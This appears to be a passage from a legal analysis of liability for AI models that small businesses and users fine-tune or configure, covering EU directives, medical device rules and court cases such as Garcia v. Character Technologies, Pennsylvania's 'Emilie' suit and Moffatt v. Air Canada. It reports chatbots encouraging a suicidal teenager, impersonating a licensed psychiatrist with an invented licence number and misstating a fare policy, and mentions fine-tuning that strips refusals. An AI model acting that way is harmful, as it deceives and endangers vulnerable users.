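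The directive would rarely help a rejected job applicant, because it covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Discrimination or lost income alone isn't enough. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, which are liable for harm to people but not for money an agent loses.

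Suppose a patient follows advice from the clinic's support bot to rinse her contact lenses in tap water and gets a serious eye infection. The clinic didn't create the original language model, but a business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, can be liable as a manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set their own test, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee and creates or increases a danger. No minimum amount of compute applies, so fine-tuning that taught the bot to give bad advice could be enough.

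The clinic might answer that the harm came from information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a newspaper wasn't liable as a manufacturer for a column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The patient would reply that a newspaper prints someone's advice, whereas the bot is software that produced the advice because its training was faulty. The patient's argument seems stronger, but courts will have to decide.

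A patient who had seen only one conversation would find it hard to prove that the bot was defective. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the clinic to disclose relevant evidence, such as its training file and test results, in an understandable form. If the clinic refuses, the court presumes that the bot was defective. The court can also presume that the bot was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient has shown that it is likely. A clinic that let an AI agent choose all the settings and kept no records would struggle to rebut these presumptions.

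In most countries, a manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but its own ignorance is not enough. Researchers have known since 2023 that harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals, so a clinic that had never heard of the problem couldn't rely on this defence. Finland doesn't allow it at all.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned medical model for free is therefore not liable under it. If the clinic builds that model into its own commercial service, it can be liable for the model's defects. It is less clear whether a large company acts commercially when it gives away a model's weights.

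### Late national laws and a withdrawn directive

Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. When Reed Smith reviewed progress less than four months before the deadline, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Some will have finished since then, but Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

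These delays matter because a directive generally can't create duties between private parties until a country adopts it into national law. If Austria misses the deadline, a patient injured there may have to rely on older rules, even if the new ones would cover the same injury in Hungary. Austrian courts would still have to interpret the older rules in line with the directive as far as possible.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful to the rejected applicant, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025, three years after proposing it. When people claimed that someone's carelessness with AI had harmed them, including through discrimination, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the carelessness had caused the AI's output. Applicants can still use ordinary discrimination law, which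 can shift the burden of proof to the employer. But they first need facts that suggest discrimination, and a ranking they never see provides few of these.

The European Parliament is divided over whether to try again. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the Act mainly regulates how businesses build and use AI, so it doesn't replace rules on who compensates a victim.

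### Devices made and used within one hospital

Software that diagnoses disease is normally a medical device, and a company that sells it usually needs approval from an independent body. Article 5(5) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation exempts health institutions from most of the Regulation's requirements for devices they make and use themselves, though the general safety and performance requirements still apply. The institution may not produce the device on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity. It must run a quality management system, document the device, publish a declaration and review experience from clinical use. It must also justify why no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs as well.

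The eye doctor might therefore be able to use her glaucoma model in her own clinic without outside approval. But she would have trouble justifying it if a company already sells suitable software, and she would lose the exemption if she lent the model to a screening service that is a separate legal entity. A hospital that built something like the fracture classifier for its own radiologists would face the same conditions.

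This exemption also affects her position under the AI Act, which treats AI in a medical device as high-risk only if the device requires assessment by an independent body. Devices that qualify for the in-house exemption don't require that assessment, so the Act's high-risk duties don't appear to apply to them. A hospital that builds its own cancer detector could therefore have fewer duties under the Act than the agency that ranks job applicants, although medical device law would still cover the detector.

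### Should small modifiers have duties?

Under the one-third rule, the answer to this question is mostly no for general-purpose models. A few months before the Commission adopted the rule, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examined the arguments on both sides. These AI governance researchers are concerned more with serious risks from powerful models than with faults in a particular use, such as hiring.

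The main argument for placing duties on modifiers is that they can undo what the law requires of the original developer. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests about chemical weapons and a customer's fine-tuning removes the refusals, rules that bind only the developer have failed. The developer can't predict every modification, and a regulator with no power over modifiers can't step in. Even a duty just to register would show regulators how many modifiers there are and what they do.

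On the other hand, modifiers are numerous and mostly small, so fixed compliance costs would burden them heavily. Some would give up useful projects, and others would ignore the rules and expect not to be caught. Regulators would have to spread their staff across many more businesses. Williams and colleagues also doubt whether modifiers can always identify the risks they create, since they have little access to the underlying model and may disable a safeguard without knowing it. This objection is especially strong for no-code users. The eye doctor could have a legal duty to preserve refusals without knowing that fine-tuning can weaken them or having a way to test for it.

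The alternatives have problems too. Developers could monitor fine-tuning and restrict risky modifications, but this is impractical once people have downloaded the model. Strict duties to do so could also lead developers to ban useful modifications or monitor customers too closely. Lawsuits can deal with dangers that no legislator foresaw, but they come after the harm, and victims often lack the evidence to win. Voluntary guidance is inexpensive, but a busy small firm can easily ignore it.

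Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers, while regulators monitor whether modified models cause harm. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of such harm, perhaps because it is hard to trace to a modification, but this is still a reason not to burden every small modifier now.

If harm does increase, they suggest requiring some people who modify a regulated model to register and show that the risk is acceptable or that they have reduced it. These duties would apply to people who knowingly make a significant change to the model's safeguards or have other reasons to think they have created an unacceptable risk. Heavy use of compute would be one warning sign among several.

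This would cover some people whom the one-third rule misses. Someone who uses the one-command program to remove a regulated model's refusals is knowingly changing its safeguards, however little compute that takes. The eye doctor would probably have no duties, because she weakens her model's refusals by accident. That is fair to her, but it leaves her patients unprotected unless someone else tests the model.

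A duty on the companies that run hosted no-code tools would do more to reduce accidental damage, because they can test every customer's model by default. The recruitment agency would still have to judge whether its old hiring decisions were fair, since the toolmaker can't know that. The duty also wouldn't cover an agency that trained an open-weight model on its own computer.

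## Court cases over chatbots set up by users and businesses

No court appears to have ruled on harm from a model that a non-expert trained with a no-code tool. The closest legal cases involve chatbots that users and businesses configured rather than trained, as far as the records show, by filling in a form or putting an assistant on a website. These cases come from the United States and Canada, where the EU's rules for providers don't apply.

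### A character made with a form

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, describes Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots called characters. The app's maker, Character Technologies, supplies some characters, and users create others by entering a name, a description and a definition. Users can keep their characters private or share them. According to the ruling, the user's text influences the character, but the replies depend mainly on the company's own programming and training data.

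Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app within a couple of months and talked mostly with characters imitating figures from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual. Another character presented itself as a licensed therapist. In his last messages, he told a character he could "come home" to her right away, and the character encouraged him to.

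Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google on claims including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices. She did not sue anyone who had created a character, so the court never considered whether a person who creates one can be liable.

The May 2025 ruling was on the defendants' request to dismiss the case. At that stage, a US judge assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and considers only whether they would support a valid claim. Nobody has established in court that the app caused the boy's death.

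### When an app counts as a product

Under Florida law, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. The defendants argued that this rule didn't apply because Character.AI was a service. Their argument had some support, since US courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. In one case, a mother blamed a video game for inspiring her son's killer, and the court refused to treat the game as a product.

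Judge Anne Conway separated the app's design from its content. She drew on an earlier Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. That court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how it worked, not any ideas it expressed.

Garcia had complained about the content of the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide, and also about the app's design. Her complaints about design were that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway allowed the product claims to the extent that they arose from the design.

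She added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This makes the distinction less strict than it sounds, since a lawyer can blame almost any harmful answer on a check the designer left out. The same argument could apply to a no-code tool that lets customers deploy a model without testing it.

The defendants also argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred the whole case. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but at that early stage she was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech. The defendants had compared the output with video games and social media without explaining why the comparison held. A later court could decide differently if it heard better arguments.

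On negligence, Conway rejected the idea that the company had taken something like custody of the boy. But she accepted that the company had a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that it could control. The only claim that failed was for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

### Google as the maker of a component

Google hadn't released the app, so Garcia needed other grounds for suing the company. One was that Google had made a component of the app. In Florida, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a sound part if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

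Garcia alleged that the founders first built the underlying model while working at Google, and that Google later supplied technology and the computing power the app depended on. Conway let the claim proceed. It would have failed if Garcia had alleged only that the founders used technology similar to technology Google had already made public. Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and told Law360 that it had not made the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

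The second ground was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia pointed to warnings from Google's researchers about the model she said the founders had used to build the app. Conway also distinguished Google's cloud services from the services in a Supreme Court case about Twitter. Those services had been open to the general public, whereas Google, according to the complaint, had tailored its services to Character Technologies.

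A company that rents the same fine-tuning tool to thousands of customers is more like Twitter, because it rarely knows what any one of them is building. But the component claim doesn't require that knowledge. A plaintiff could argue that a hosted fine-tuning service participates substantially because it supplies the model and runs the training that adapts it. The developer of an open-weight model that the customer downloaded and trained alone would be harder to hold liable, unless the original model was defective.

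### Settlement and bankruptcy

In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case before trial, along with several other families' lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

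The settlement left no final precedent. Other courts can use Conway's reasoning, but they don't have to follow a trial judge's preliminary ruling, which no appeals court reviewed.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company asked to sell its assets free of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, claimants generally have to seek payment from the proceeds rather than the buyer.

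The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports winning bids of over $32 million for the platform and $20 million from Disney for a licence and certain other assets. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

State attorneys general want any buyer of Character.AI to accept conditions, including better age checks and the removal of characters that pose as doctors, therapists or lawyers. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises their court notice, in which they point out that the company's limits on chats with minors are voluntary and that a buyer could drop them. The buyer has promised to keep the existing safety standards.

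### A user-made psychiatrist and Section 230

The clearest case about a user-made character began on 1 May 2026, when Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies over a character called "Emilie". An investigator had searched the app for "psychiatry" and found Emilie, described as a doctor of psychiatry. Emilie offered to carry out an assessment, claimed to hold a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave a made-up licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

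Duane Morris's *No AI Law, No Problem* explains that Pennsylvania could sue Character.AI without a new AI law by relying on its decades-old Medical Practice Act. The state argues that the company itself practised medicine without a licence, and it sued the platform rather than the user who created the Emilie character. A company spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* declined to discuss the case but referred to the characters as user-created.

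That description matters because of Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects online services from liability for content supplied by others. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget predicted that the company would use the law as a defence. The protection doesn't cover content that the service helped create, and Emilie's words came from both a user and the company's model. The phrase "doctor of psychiatry" would be someone else's content if a user typed it into the form, but the company seems to be the source of the licence number if its model invented it.

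The Garcia ruling doesn't mention Section 230, and no court appears to have settled how the law applies to user-made characters. In August 2026, a federal appeals court for the western states held in *California v. Meta*, a social media case, that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses to apply Section 230. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises the decision for exposing services to long and costly lawsuits. A platform in those states that loses that defence early now has more reason to settle, but the ruling doesn't bind the Pennsylvania court.

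Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders in January, alleging that the app led children to harm themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first such suit by a state. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses private lawsuits, but states can usually keep enforcing their laws.

### Air Canada's wrong answer

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the case closest to that of a small firm with a faulty support bot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out requests after travel.

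Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused. It admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was "responsible for all the information on its website".

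Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation and found that Moffatt had proved all five elements. The airline owed him a duty of care because it was selling him a service. Its statement was misleading, and it had been careless in making it. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The link to the correct policy didn't help the airline, because a customer has no reason to think that one part of a website is more reliable than another.

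Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and would have paid C$979.48 at the reduced fares, so the damages were C$650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and both sides argued the case without lawyers. Air Canada also gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model at all. Rivers could still find that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and he did so without examining who had built it or how anyone had tested it. Under this reasoning, a business that bought its chatbot from a supplier would also have been liable.

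### An injured patient's claims

If the eye doctor's clinic were in the United States, the simplest claim for the patient harmed by the support bot's tap-water advice would be negligence against the clinic, which provided the bot to its patients. Courts generally ask what a reasonably careful clinic would have done, so the doctor's lack of training in machine learning would be a weak defense. The patient's lawyer would ask whether any clinician had checked the old replies or the bot's answers about lenses.

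A claim against the platform depends much more on where the fault came from. The table gives a rough assessment of three faults from earlier sections, none of which a court has tested:

| Fault | Claim against the clinic | Claim against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice copied from the clinic's old replies | Strong | Weak, because the platform couldn't know the advice was wrong |
| Refusals lost during fine-tuning | Depends on what the clinic tested | Stronger if the platform neither tested nor warned |
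| A glaucoma model's score inflated by a default random split | Fairly strong, since published advice to clinicians covers the problem | Arguable, since the tool could have asked about repeat patients |

If the model had stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, the patient could cite the tests that OpenAI and Microsoft run on fine-tuned models before deployment as evidence that a safer design was practical. A platform that offered no such test would have to explain why it didn't.

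A plaintiff who sues over a missing warning has to show that a warning would have prevented the harm. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers, and Conway required no more at that early stage. But under Florida law, a plaintiff who didn't read an existing warning can't claim that its wording caused the harm. Google's documentation already explains how to avoid data leakage when using its AutoML for tables, so a clinic that never read it would struggle to recover its own losses from Google. The clinic's patient is in a different position because she wouldn't be expected to read that documentation.

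### Terms that shift the risk

The platform's contract can move much of the cost back to the clinic. In its 2024 terms of use for ordinary ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI told users to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". It capped its liability at $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever was greater, and required business users to cover its costs if someone else sued over their use of the service. Companies that fine-tune models sign separate business terms.

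With a $20 monthly subscription, the cap is $240. If the clinic had set up its bot under such terms and had to pay the patient $50,000, it could recover at most $240 from the platform, even if the platform was partly to blame. If the patient sued the platform instead, the clinic might have to pay for the platform's defence.

These terms bind the clinic but not the patient, who never agreed to them. Courts may also refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term. Even users who did agree may be able to escape the terms. Garcia disavowed any contract her son had made as a minor, and Conway allowed a related claim over the son's subscription fees and data to proceed. Air Canada lost its contract defence because it never gave the tribunal a copy of the terms it said protected it.

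### California's AB 316 and broader proposals

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, added by AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused" the harm. The rule covers the clinic as well as the platform, and it would rule out an argument like the one Rivers attributed to Air Canada.

Liability isn't automatic, because defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the harm or that anyone could have foreseen it. Foreseeability could matter if a bot fine-tuned on bad lens advice began giving dangerous answers about something else. A small clinic could plausibly say it had never imagined this. A company that sells fine-tuning would find that harder to argue, because researchers have been publishing on this effect, called emergent misalignment, since February 2025.

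Colorado took a different approach in 2024, when it passed a law requiring developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Only the attorney general could enforce the law as passed, so an applicant whom the recruitment agency's model had unfairly rejected couldn't have sued under it. The legislature postponed the law the following year.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further by treating AI systems as products under federal law and letting injured people sue. As introduced, the bill would hold deployers liable as developers if they substantially modify a system, which might include a clinic that fine-tunes a model. It would also bar developers from unreasonably limiting their own liability in contracts with deployers, so a $240 cap might not be enforceable.
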